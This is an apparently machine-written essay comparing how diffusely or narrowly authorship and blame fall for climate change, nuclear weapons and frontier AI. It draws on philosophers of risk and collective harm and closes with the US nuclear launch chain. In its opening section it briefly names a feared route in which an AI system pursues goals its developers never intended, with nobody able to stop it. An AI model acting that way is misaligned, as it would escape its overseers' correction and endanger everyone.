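# Diffuse and concentrated authorship of global catastrophic risk: climate change, nuclear weapons and frontier AI

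## The three risks and the claim about who is to blame

A global catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of civilization, up to and including human extinction. Climate change, nuclear weapons and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are three commonly cited sources, and all of them, unlike an asteroid, come from human decisions. They differ in how many people make those decisions. Billions of people burn fuel and buy things that took fuel to make. A nuclear strike needs an order from one of a few heads of government, and a small number of companies train the largest AI models. This difference could mean that the people who run those companies are more clearly to blame for the danger they create than the people whose emissions warm the planet. That depends on what blame requires and on whether this account of the number of decision-makers is right.

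### Who creates each danger

Climate change harms people through heat, flood, fire and failed harvests. The catastrophic risk comes mostly from changes that nobody could undo, such as the loss of ice sheets or a shift in ocean circulation. Ordinary acts such as driving, heating, farming and making steel cause the warming. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equal to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far, mainly because of coal, oil and gas, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports. UNEP also estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide at the present rate, about 200 billion tonnes, would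 raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. At that ratio, an average person's share of roughly five tonnes a year would add two or three trillionths of a degree. But the G20 economies account for three quarters of emissions, and an energy minister or the head of a coal company makes decisions about far more fuel than any household burns.

A nuclear war would kill by blast, fire and radiation, and soot from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cause famine far from any target. At the start of 2026 nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They had deployed an estimated 4,012 warheads and kept some 2,100 to 2,200 of these on ballistic missiles at high alert. Very few people can give the launch order that would turn this danger into a catastrophe, and in the United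 States the president can do so without anyone else's agreement, a power known as sole authority. Many more people built the weapons, pay for them and keep them ready. So the number of authors depends on whether the question is about the launch or the arsenal.

The danger from frontier AI is the least settled of the three. People who worry about it usually describe two routes to disaster. Someone could use a model to make a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure, or an AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended, with nobody able to stop it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely either is and, unlike climate scientists, have no long series of measurements to argue from. The acts that create the risk are training a model more capable than its predecessors and then putting it to use, either by selling access or by running it inside the company. Only a few companies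 can afford the computing power this training requires. The people with a real say over a training run (chief executives, senior researchers, board members, the largest investors) probably number in the dozens at each company. Thousands of engineers carry out the work, and a large part of the public uses the resulting models.

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, once answered the related question of where fewer than ten people could make the most difference. He put nuclear weapons at the top, because the American president has the power to launch them, and climate change at the bottom. AI came in between, together with asteroids and biosecurity. Baum drew on the theory of collective action. Cutting emissions is an "aggregate effort", which means the result depends on the sum of what everybody does, in this case over decades and in every sector of the economy. Launching a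 missile is a "single best effort", which means one success is enough. Finding a technical solution for AI that other developers then adopt might be one too. Baum left the size of the risks out of the comparison and added that dealing with any of them takes far more than ten people.

His ordering concerns influence, not blame, and having the power to reduce a danger is no evidence of having created it. A few officials could do a great deal about an incoming asteroid, for example, even though it would be nobody's fault. His example for AI was likewise a research group that makes the technology safer.

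### Imposing a risk

To impose a risk is to expose others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm comes about. Philosophers often start from Russian roulette. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) discusses a version in which A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never learns what A did. A has harmed nobody in the ordinary sense, but he has surely wronged B, and a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him. The example matters for AI and nuclear weapons because the feared catastrophe has not happened. If wronging people required harming them, nobody could be culpable for that catastrophe until it had happened, when it would be too late to blame anyone.

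Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others, so people cannot have a right against every risk. A man who makes toast exposes his neighbour to a minute chance of dying in a fire, but the neighbour has no right that he stop. The obvious solution is a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Smith sets out two objections to it. The first is that an act can be outrageous even when the risk is tiny. Suppose A picks a six-chamber revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which holds a bullet, then points it at B and pulls the trigger. B's risk is one in 600,000, which may fall below any sensible threshold, but the act is still outrageous. The second objection concerns risks spread over many victims. Suppose a polluter can tip a chemical into a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning his only neighbour, or into a river,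 with a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning each of a million people downstream. A threshold set between those two figures would condemn only the pond, though with the river it is more likely than not that somebody gets poisoned. The expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by the probability that an act causes it) is a thousand times greater with the river.

One household's emissions look rather like the river case, because they add a tiny amount to the danger facing each of an enormous number of people. Extinction risk is different because each person alive faces the full probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. No threshold for individual risk could therefore make a large extinction risk look small by dividing it among people.

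No standard moral theory specifies exactly when imposing a risk is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk proposes a right against exposure to risk that other considerations can override. It bases part of its answer on reciprocity. For example, A may endanger B by driving because B may do the same to A. Reciprocity gives ordinary emitters some defence against one another's complaints, but much less against those of poor people who emit little, or of people not yet born, who cannot endanger anyone now alive. The leaders of an AI company would also have trouble invoking it, since hardly anyone outside the industry imposes a comparable risk on them. They would have to point to the technology's benefits instead.

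The same entry lists features of a risky act that matter morally besides the probability and severity of the harm, including who causally contributes, how, and with what intentions. Authorship here means this relation between people and a risk that their decisions create or increase. It is diffuse when very many people each add a tiny part, and concentrated when a few people can each change the risk noticeably. These are the ends of a scale, and the same risk can fall at different points on it depending on which decisions one counts.

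### What blame requires

Authorship of a wrong does not by itself make someone culpable, meaning open to blame for it. Philosophers usually also require control and foresight. On one standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person has control if they could have done otherwise. The same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates foresight with the case of John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he caused the injury but may well not be to blame for it. If he made that mistake because he never read the warning sign above the button, his ignorance is probably his own fault, and most philosophers would not excuse him.

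Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Some think John must have believed that this kind of injury might follow, while others think it enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. Many ask only whether a reasonable person would have foreseen it. The disagreement matters for AI because nobody can describe in advance exactly how a model would cause a catastrophe. On the strict view, a developer could escape blame because of that uncertainty. On the looser views, a general awareness of serious danger is enough, and most drivers have that awareness about the climate too.

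Someone with both control and foresight may still have a justification or an excuse. A justification denies that the act was wrong, all things considered, as when a developer argues that AI will cure more people than it endangers. An excuse concedes the wrong but denies that the person deserves all or part of the blame, as when a developer pleads that nobody could have known. "If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a justification if building the model first really makes the world safer. Otherwise it is at best an excuse that the developer acted under pressure.

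Causing a harm, being culpable for it and owing its repair are three separate matters. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* describes a hypothetical person who flicks a light switch that somebody has secretly rigged to a bomb. She causes the explosion but is not responsible for it in the sense that reflects on her as an agent. Even when a person is responsible in that sense, it takes a further argument to show that she must compensate the victims. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles for who should pay for climate action: those who caused the problem, those who can afford it and those who benefited from it. None of these principles requires showing that anyone is to blame. A wealthy country might owe a great deal under the second without having done anything wrong, so the amount a country owes is poor evidence of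 its culpability.

### The problem of many hands

Blame can be hard to place even when authorship is concentrated, because even a small company is made up of many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson wrote that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two usual responses, blaming the person at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole, because both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person was a cause of the outcome and acted voluntarily.

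In his later *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects an official's excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. He also holds that an oil executive can be responsible for a crew's skipped procedure without having foreseen that particular lapse, if he should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make such lapses likely. He adds that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had.

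Even so, Thompson concedes that the faults found in individuals may add up to much less than the disaster. Part of his remedy is to assign named people in advance to oversee how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if it fails. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more optimistic and think that sweeping conclusions about gaps in individual responsibility are premature.

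Thompson's problem of many hands concerns people who hold offices with assigned duties. This description fits a nuclear command or an AI company quite well, but it fits the world's emitters badly because they have no common organisation, no division of labour and no one whose job is to prevent the result. Assigning responsibility is presumably harder among billions of strangers than inside a company, which gives some support to the claim about AI.

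### The argument and its three readings

That claim can take the form of a short argument:

1. A few people decide whether to train and release frontier AI models.
2. Those people know that the models might contribute to a global catastrophe.
3. Each of them could refrain.
4. Therefore they are more clearly culpable for the risk they impose than ordinary emitters are for climate change.

The premises correspond to concentrated authorship, foresight and control, but they leave two gaps. They don't rule out a justification or an excuse, and they don't mention emitters, although the conclusion compares the two groups. The missing premise about emitters has to be something like "one person's emissions change too little to matter" or "people have no reasonable way to avoid their emissions". It cannot be that emitters are ignorant, because most adults in rich countries know that burning fuel warms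 the climate. Premise 3 also needs care, because a developer may be free to stop, but stopping may not make the world any safer if a rival carries on.

Nuclear weapons are a useful check on whether premises like 1 to 3 are enough for blame. The leaders of nuclear-armed states are few, they know what the weapons do, and they could at least try to disarm. Many people nonetheless think that deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to prevent an attack, justifies the weapons. Anyone who accepts that defence already thinks that such premises are not enough for blame.

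The phrase "more clearly culpable" has at least three meanings. One is that each author bears more blame, so that one AI executive does a graver wrong than one commuter. This claim gains plausibility almost automatically when the group is small, because if ten people and eight billion people created equal dangers, the average member of the smaller group would have contributed 800 million times as much. But contribution is different from blame, and someone who contributed a great deal with a good justification may bear none.

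The phrase can also be a claim about evidence, meaning that we can be more certain someone is to blame. A signed approval for a training run points to a particular person on a particular date, and no comparable record exists for a degree of warming. One could be quite sure that an executive acted wrongly and still think the wrong was modest. The problem of many hands challenges this reading most directly, because it concerns the difficulty of identifying who is responsible.

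The claim may instead be that the total wrong is greater. That depends on how bad the harm would be, how probable the acts make it and how weak the reasons for them are, not on the number of authors. For AI, researchers dispute the probability. If Thompson is right that personal faults need not add up to the size of the disaster, we also can't work out how much wrong each person did by dividing the total among them.

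People take five main positions on the argument. Some hold that tiny contributions carry little or no blame. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes this view when he denies that individuals are obliged not to go for a drive just for fun. Others hold that tiny contributions carry real blame, because small chances of harm to very many people add up. A third group defends the argument as it stands and considers AI's few decision-makers plainly culpable, whether or not emitters are. A fourth group holds that climate change also has few authors, including the "carbon majors", the largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement, to which a database traces emissions. A fifth group denies premise 1, arguing that investors, chip makers, governments and customers are also authors of AI risk.

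## Whether one person's emissions wrong anyone

Comparing AI developers with ordinary emitters requires a premise about the emitters, and the most popular one is that one person's emissions change too little to matter. If that is true, a commuter bears no blame for climate change, however much damage the warming does, and it would not take much for the head of an AI company to be more clearly culpable. If it is false, the comparison depends on how much harm each of them risks and what excuses they have. Philosophers have mostly debated the premise using the example of a single car ride.

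### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, examines a series of moral principles and concludes that none of them obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. His example is driving a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a Sunday afternoon, just for fun. He sets aside trips to work or to the shops because people may have good enough reasons for those. If any ordinary emissions are wrong, those from a drive taken only for pleasure should be.

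The natural ground for condemning the drive is the harm principle, which forbids acts that harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the drive harms nobody. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which would happen even if he stayed at home, and which he could not cause by driving for years if nobody else burned fuel. He contrasts the drive with pouring cyanide into a river, which may kill somebody who drinks from it downstream. Greenhouse gases do no harm in small quantities, he thinks, so the driver is more like someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is about to flood from torrential rain. The drive may raise the global temperature infinitesimally, though he doubts even that. The harm to people comes from storms, floods and heat waves, and nobody can trace one of those to a particular car.

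Sinnott-Armstrong admits that an act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in helps cause the death. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. We say that striking a match caused a fire, and don't mention the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. Sunday drivers don't intend to warm the planet, and driving isn't unusual.

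This is the weakest part of his case. Intention matters to blame, and rarity may affect which cause we single out, but neither can turn an act that did nothing into a cause. Someone who knew about the passenger and joined in pushing for the exercise would still have helped to kill him. Dennis Thompson's test for a cause gives this result without reference to motives, because the sixth person's push would have been necessary if only two other people had been pushing.

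*It's Not My Fault* also rejects the principle that we must not join a group whose acts together cause harm. Suppose everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that it isn't wrong for one more person to talk at the same volume, given that the others will carry on anyway. Or suppose the government sends everyone a cheque for $600, and paying for them will mean slashing programmes for the poor. If everybody else is going to cash theirs, one person does no wrong by cashing another. The paper also rejects the principle that we must not do what would be disastrous if everyone did it, since it would be disastrous if nobody had children and yet a person may decide to have none. The airport and cheque cases are no-difference arguments, which defend an act on the ground that the outcome would be the same without it. An AI developer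 with determined rivals can offer one too.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it would be morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed, but he denies that they breach an obligation. He thinks governments are obliged to deal with climate change, as they are to mend an unsafe bridge, and that the citizen's duty is to get the government to do its job. He would rather people enjoyed their Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against it. But one person's vote or letter is about as unlikely to change the climate as one person's drive, so if futility excuses the drive, it seems to excuse not voting as well.

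*What's the Harm in Climate Change?* (Godoy 2017) raises another difficulty for shifting the duty to governments. Those who favour the shift excuse individuals because their acts are neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, are a normal part of life and have no clear victims. Godoy argues that the same definition of harm excuses states. One country's emissions are not enough to cause global warming, the planet would warm without them, and they come from ordinary economic activity. If the defence works equally well for a Sunday driver and for the government of a large industrial country, it is probably flawed.

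### Emergent harm

If no single drive causes any warming, it is puzzling how all the drives together can. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, suggest that dangerous climate change may be emergent, meaning that it is a property of the whole that the parts don't have to any degree. Oil is slimy, for example, though a single molecule of it isn't even slightly slimy, whereas the oil's mass is just the sum of its molecules' masses. They point out that the effect of greenhouse gases depends on how the molecules are arranged. If the same molecules formed a sheet one molecule thick, far from the earth's surface, most of the heat they re-emitted would miss the planet and they would not change the climate. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that their opponents haven't ruled out emergence, but they don't claim to have proved it.

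They deny only that people are morally required to refrain from such drives. Improbable Research (2018) quotes their caveat that it may well be "optimal or virtuous" to refrain. They think anyone who wants to establish a moral requirement has to deal with the very complicated path from a single exhaust pipe to a storm or a drought.

The analogy with oil doesn't fit the physics well. Each molecule of carbon dioxide can on its own absorb heat radiation and send some of it back towards the ground. How the molecules are arranged affects how much difference each one makes, but each still makes some difference. Warming is therefore more like mass, to which every molecule contributes, than like the sliminess of oil.

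Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have a better case about harm than about warming. A sea wall either holds or bursts, and it may hold across a range of slightly different sea levels, so most small additions of gas could leave everyone behind it unaffected. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) gives the obvious reply, which starts from a collection of molecules large enough to cause some harm. If there is a minimum size below which the collection would not have caused that harm, the molecule that brings it up to that size makes the difference. If there is no minimum, because the harm grows gradually, each addition does a little of it.

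They also say that a drive could at most bring some harm forward by a fraction of a second. This is a larger concession than it seems, because while dying a fraction of a second early is hardly a loss, enough such fractions add up to years of life, and climate change's harms include lost years of life.

Dieveney (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Global Warming*, holds that the climate is so complex that it is impossible, even in principle, to determine how much any particular emission contributes. He doesn't conclude that nobody is responsible. He borrows supervaluation, a method philosophers use for vague words, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. It could then be true that a driver contributed to the harm even though there is no exact amount of her contribution.

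### Jamieson's bicycles

The philosopher Dale Jamieson approached the question through our reactions to theft. He described a series of cases about two people called Jack and Jill, which run roughly as follows:

1. Jack steals Jill's bicycle.
2. Jack is one of a number of strangers who, acting independently, each take one part of Jill's bicycle until nothing is left.
3. Jack takes one part from each of a large number of bicycles, including Jill's.
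4. Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, which starts a chain of events that ends with Jill, on another continent, losing hers.
5. Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials essential for making bicycles, so that she can never have one.
6. Jack and a great many strangers, acting independently, set off events that prevent a great many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles.

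Everybody agrees that the ordinary theft is wrong and that Jack is to blame for it. People become less sure as the series goes on, and many see no individual wrongdoing in the last case, which is the one most like climate change. Jamieson thinks common ideas of responsibility developed around cases like the first and fit the modern world badly. He does not infer from these doubts that Jack is innocent.

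Blame in the series depends more on what people know than on how many people are involved. The strangers who strip Jill's bicycle are all thieves, and a man who takes a bell from each of a hundred bicycles has stolen a hundred times. Blame drops sharply once Jack goes to the shop, because he is no longer taking anything he knows belongs to someone else and has no reason to expect his actions to harm Jill. If he knows that the shop sells stolen bicycles, much of the blame returns, even though Jill is still on another continent. Large numbers and long distances reduce blame mainly because they make it harder for people to see the effects of what they do, and most emitters in rich countries now know roughly what the effects of their emissions are.

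Knowing that emissions do harm may still not be enough to make one person's emissions wrong. *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, grants that one person's emissions do an infinitesimal amount of harm, but asks which moral principle a parent violates by driving to pick up the children from soccer practice, given that the parent doesn't intend the harm and the risk is very small. Several people have tried to estimate how much harm one person's emissions do, so the claim that the risk is very small can be checked, at least roughly.

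### Estimates of the harm

In 2011, the philosopher John Nolt published the best-known estimate of the harm done by one person's emissions. *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall, 2011) describes his calculation. Nolt estimated that an average American born in 1960 is responsible for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases that will have contributed to climate change by 2040. He then supposed that climate change might cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years, which would make the average American responsible for the suffering or death of one person. The number of victims is a guess about a very long period, and doubling it to four billion would double the result to two.

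Kawall objects that being one two-billionth responsible for harming two billion people is not the same as being fully responsible for harming one. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the dose among two billion people. Dividing it is surely far better, since few people, if any, would be harmed. He thinks one person's emissions are like the diluted poison and do harm only when combined with other people's. He adds that an American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose her job and her healthcare, which would be like swallowing the full dose herself to spare two billion people a trace of it.

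The diluted poison is harmless, though, because only one person is handing it out. If two billion people each divided a lethal dose among the same two billion victims, every victim would receive a full dose and die, making one death for every poisoner. Kawall admits in a note that the analogy is imperfect, partly because we know, or should know, that billions of other people are emitting too. Once their emissions are counted, Nolt's figure of one victim each looks reasonable as an average, though some people's emissions may do more harm than others' of the same size.

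John Broome, a philosopher and economist who helped to write a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has estimated how much an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives. His *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024) summarises the estimate, which he calls very tentative. The total is six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

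Daniel Bressler estimated the deaths caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Mother Jones' *Here's Some Depressing Math* (2021) reports his result as one premature death from higher temperatures for every 4,434 tonnes, about what 3.5 Americans emit in their lifetimes. That makes 0.29 deaths per American, though IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* warns against reading this as a third of a killing by each of them. The uncertainty is large. Bressler's abstract, quoted in PJ Media's *Another Noble Lie* (2021), gives a central figure of 0.000226 deaths per tonne and a range from minus 0.000171 to 0.000678. A negative figure would mean that the extra tonne saves lives on balance, presumably because fewer people die of cold.

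These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Nolt includes suffering as well as death and looks a thousand years ahead, whereas Bressler counts only deaths from temperature up to 2100. Nolt also divides up the total damage from all emissions, while Bressler estimates the harm from one extra tonne on top of the rest. Broome's two figures depend on how other people behave, with the same emissions doing about thirteen times as much harm in a world that hardly responds as in one that makes a fair effort. Broome also counts years of life, a much smaller unit than deaths. If each of Bressler's deaths came twenty years early, 0.29 deaths would amount to nearly six lost years of life, close to Broome's higher figure.

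A 25-mile Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car emits around 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide. On Bressler's central estimate, about 310,000 such drives would cause one death. An average American coal plant emits about four million tonnes in a year, which would cause 904 deaths on the same estimate. Whoever decides to keep the plant running for a year therefore controls about as much carbon dioxide as 3,000 Americans emit in their lifetimes.

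### The threshold argument

Dividing deaths by drives makes sense only if the result is informative about each drive. The usual justification starts from the possibility that nearly all drives do nothing and a few do a great deal. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Shelly Kagan used the example of a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only the customer who completes a batch affects how many chickens die, and that customer causes 25 deaths. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the sequence has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected result of buying a chicken is one more death.

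In general, suppose that one act in every N triggers a harm of size H, and that you don't know which. The chance that yours is the one is 1/N. The expected harm of your act is then

(1/N) × H = H/N,

which is the same as if each act had done an equal share of the damage. The result doesn't depend on how the harm is really distributed. Write h(k) for the harm that results from k acts. The total harm from n acts is the sum of the steps from h(0) to h(1), from h(1) to h(2), and so on up to h(n). If every step were zero the total would be zero. So if the total is positive, some of the steps must be positive, and their average is the total divided by n.

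Kagan thought that all cases of collective harm work like this, including those in which nobody can feel the effect of a single act. He argued that if a victim feels no pain at the start of a long series of tiny increases and is in agony at the end, his honest answer to whether it hurts must change at some point. Julia Nefsky, replying to Kagan, denied that there has to be a triggering act. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, but there need be no particular hair whose loss made him bald, because baldness has no sharp boundary. If pain is vague in the same way, there may be no act that triggers it, and so no 1/N chance that yours is the one. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong use baldness to make a similar point about emissions, as Vance (2025) discusses in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*.

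Nefsky's objection is strongest for harms that vary by degree, such as discomfort or pain, and much weaker for death. Whether somebody survives a heat wave is not usually vague, and deaths come in whole numbers. If a large quantity of extra emissions raises the death toll from 1,000 to 1,001, one of the small additions that make up that quantity must cause the increase. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Nolt, who counts suffering, than for Broome and Bressler.

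The probability of 1/N is a separate assumption and can be wrong. A customer who watched the butcher sell the first chicken of a batch knows that her own purchase won't complete the batch. Likewise, if a driver knew that the only danger was the loss of one ice sheet, and that the world was already well past the point of losing it, she could ignore that danger when deciding whether to drive. But the climate has a great many thresholds, including one for every sea wall and every person vulnerable to heat, and hardly any driver could have grounds for thinking that she is safely between them all.

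Broome reaches the same conclusion from the fact that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small disturbance now can lead to completely different weather a few decades later. In the reconstruction of his 2019 article given by Bakshi (2023) in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, your Sunday drive will cause typhoons to form at other times and places, killing some people who would otherwise have lived and sparing others who would otherwise have died. Nobody can know whether the drive will do good or harm overall, and the two are about equally likely. Its expected harm is still positive because more carbon dioxide makes the climate worse on average. Broome's essay *The focus on emissions* stresses that climate models can predict this average effect, though nobody can predict the effect of a single act.

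Bakshi replies that the argument condemns far too much. People who exercise breathe out up to eight times as much carbon dioxide as people who sit still, so exercise would be wrong, and we would have to skip a breath whenever we could do so without giving anything up. He adds that staying at home disturbs the atmosphere too, so both driving and not driving would be wrong. He also thinks Broome can't consistently recommend offsetting one's emissions, because removing a tonne somewhere else doesn't undo the typhoons.

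Broome can answer these complaints if an act's expected harm is measured against the alternative. The random effects of driving and of staying at home are equally likely to be good or bad, so they cancel out, leaving only the effect of the extra carbon dioxide from driving. Breathing adds almost no carbon dioxide on balance, since plants recently took the carbon we exhale out of the air. An offset that really works also removes the effect of the extra carbon dioxide.

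Bakshi has a stronger objection concerning the social cost of carbon, the estimate of damage per tonne on which Broome relies. One of the models that economists use to estimate it adds a billion tonnes of carbon to a scenario, calculates the extra damage and divides it by a billion. Someone who denies that individual emissions do harm can accept the figure for the billion tonnes but reject the division. Bakshi also accuses Broome of treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided up. The division of damage is sound enough, because the average damage from a billion one-tonne steps is their total damage divided by a billion, but it doesn't measure responsibility. Expected harm measures the risk a person imposes, and someone with a good excuse may bear much less blame than that measure suggests, or none.

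Emitters have a better excuse the more they would have to give up to stop. Broome thinks that very few rich people have an excuse, because a tonne of emissions does far more harm than it costs them to avoid it. Kawall's worry about jobs and healthcare concerns the attempt to cut emissions to almost nothing. The two views are compatible, and together they suggest that people are to blame for the emissions they could easily do without, and little or not at all for the rest.

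At Bressler's rate, a Sunday drive causes about twice as many expected deaths as the revolver shot in Smith's example, which had a one-in-600,000 chance of killing its target. Most people would still think the gunman much worse, presumably because he aims at someone and has no reason to fire, while the driver means no harm and is driving for pleasure. If expected harm is the right measure of risk, the driver and the head of an AI company differ in how much risk they impose, and any further difference in blame must come from their intentions and reasons.

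It may be harder to say whom the driver wrongs. Broome (2024) discusses Sarah, who is alive 150 years from now and has a poor life because the present generation let the climate deteriorate. She can't complain that this generation did her an injustice, because if people had cut their emissions they would have travelled less and lived differently, different children would have been born, and Sarah would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It applies to most of the victims in Nolt's thousand-year estimate, but not to people who are already alive, including many of those who will die of heat before 2100. It also leaves open whether making the future worse is wrong for some other reason.

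### Blame without a difference

Some philosophers think we should not judge a person's contribution by its size. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the past, each torturer turned one victim's switch a thousand times. Each turn raised the current imperceptibly, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it absurd that this change could make the torturers innocent. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

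On this view, spreading a harm across many victims doesn't reduce the blame for it, and each torturer is as bad as he was when he tortured one victim alone. Emitters could then bear serious blame even if Nefsky is right that no single emission triggers anything. But the torturers mean to cause pain and could stop without giving up anything of value. Without those features, the verdict is less certain, as Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a noisy airport shows. It is also unclear which car trips belong to the harmful set, because cancelling any of countless different combinations of them could have prevented a given flood.

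Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss a similar case, in which 23 senators stab Julius Caesar and no single stab is necessary for his death. They agree that every senator is responsible, but say this is because the senators conspired and meant to kill him. Sunday drivers have not conspired or meant to harm anyone.

Christopher Kutz built a general theory on this kind of idea in *Complicity* (2000). He holds that a person is accountable for a joint wrong if she intentionally takes part in it, regardless of how much difference her part makes. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where the city would still have burned without any one airman. The principle covers only people who intend to do their part in something they are doing together. Motorists who share a road have no such intention, so the principle gives no direct reason to call them complicit in climate change.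 It applies much more readily to people who work for a common purpose inside an organisation, such as a missile crew or the staff of an AI company.

Other philosophers have tried to find duties for people who share no such purpose. Elizabeth Kahn considers foreseeable harms that arise only because many people act without coordinating. She argues that individuals ought to help create institutions that can prevent these harms, and that they have duties of restraint when serious harm is imminent. *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* (2024) accepts that a loose group of emitters can cause harm they could have foreseen and avoided, but disputes the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps's account of the duties that follow. On either approach, an emitter's main failing is probably that she did nothing to help organise a solution.

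Säde Hormio, who works on collective responsibility, looks at the groups emitters already belong to. A state or a company can make decisions and change course, which the mass of the world's drivers can't do, and its members share some responsibility for what it does. Like Sinnott-Armstrong, Hormio thinks a citizen's duty is to press her government to act, but she counts a citizen's failure to do so as part of her responsibility for the harm itself. Blame varies with a person's position in the group. A pensioner with one vote bears very little, while the manager of an electricity company may bear a good deal even if her own emissions are low.

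## Who decides on nuclear use, and who built the arsenal

The order to launch an American nuclear strike would be the last of many decisions. One person can give that order and would be easy to identify, so nuclear weapons look like the best case for the view that when only a few people create a danger, they are culpable for it. But other people made most of the earlier decisions, some of them decades ago.

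### The minutes before a launch

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, treats the president's sole authority over nuclear use as inherent in his role as commander in chief. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces the power mainly to policy tradition, starting with a 1948 National Security Council paper.

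The procedure dates from the cold war, when planners worried most about a surprise attack. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If land-based missiles were on their way, events would go roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Officers in Colorado and Nebraska judge how likely it is that the attack is real, and the president may hear of it within minutes. Ground radars can confirm the missiles only about ten minutes after launch.
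2. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers join an emergency call. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces, probably briefs the president on a book of prepared strikes. The president has less than ten minutes to listen and decide, and he may decide to wait.
3. If he chooses a strike, he reads out a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". The code proves who he is but doesn't unlock any weapon.
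4. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the crews. This can take as little as a minute.
5. The crews check the message against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

### Where somebody could refuse

The officers who interpret the warning can judge it a false alarm, and the president may then never hear of it. If he does, his advisers can object to a launch but can't stop him from ordering one. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" for a launch but not to the chain of command.

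The officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command are best placed to refuse an order, because they can see whether the country is under attack. Military law obliges them to disobey an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called for a strike out of the blue he would ask what was going on, and that he couldn't imagine officers simply complying. The Congressional Research Service, however, thinks doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

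Refusal would be harder in wartime, when more orders are legal. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He considers such a strike proportionate, provided someone can show that it would save those Americans.

The crews who turn the keys know almost nothing about why the order was given, and have to presume it is lawful. Disobeying a lawful order can bring five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and only two crews need to turn their keys. The launch could therefore go ahead even if all six officers in three crews refused. Four officers could prevent it if each belonged to a different crew, but they would have very little time to find out what the others were doing.

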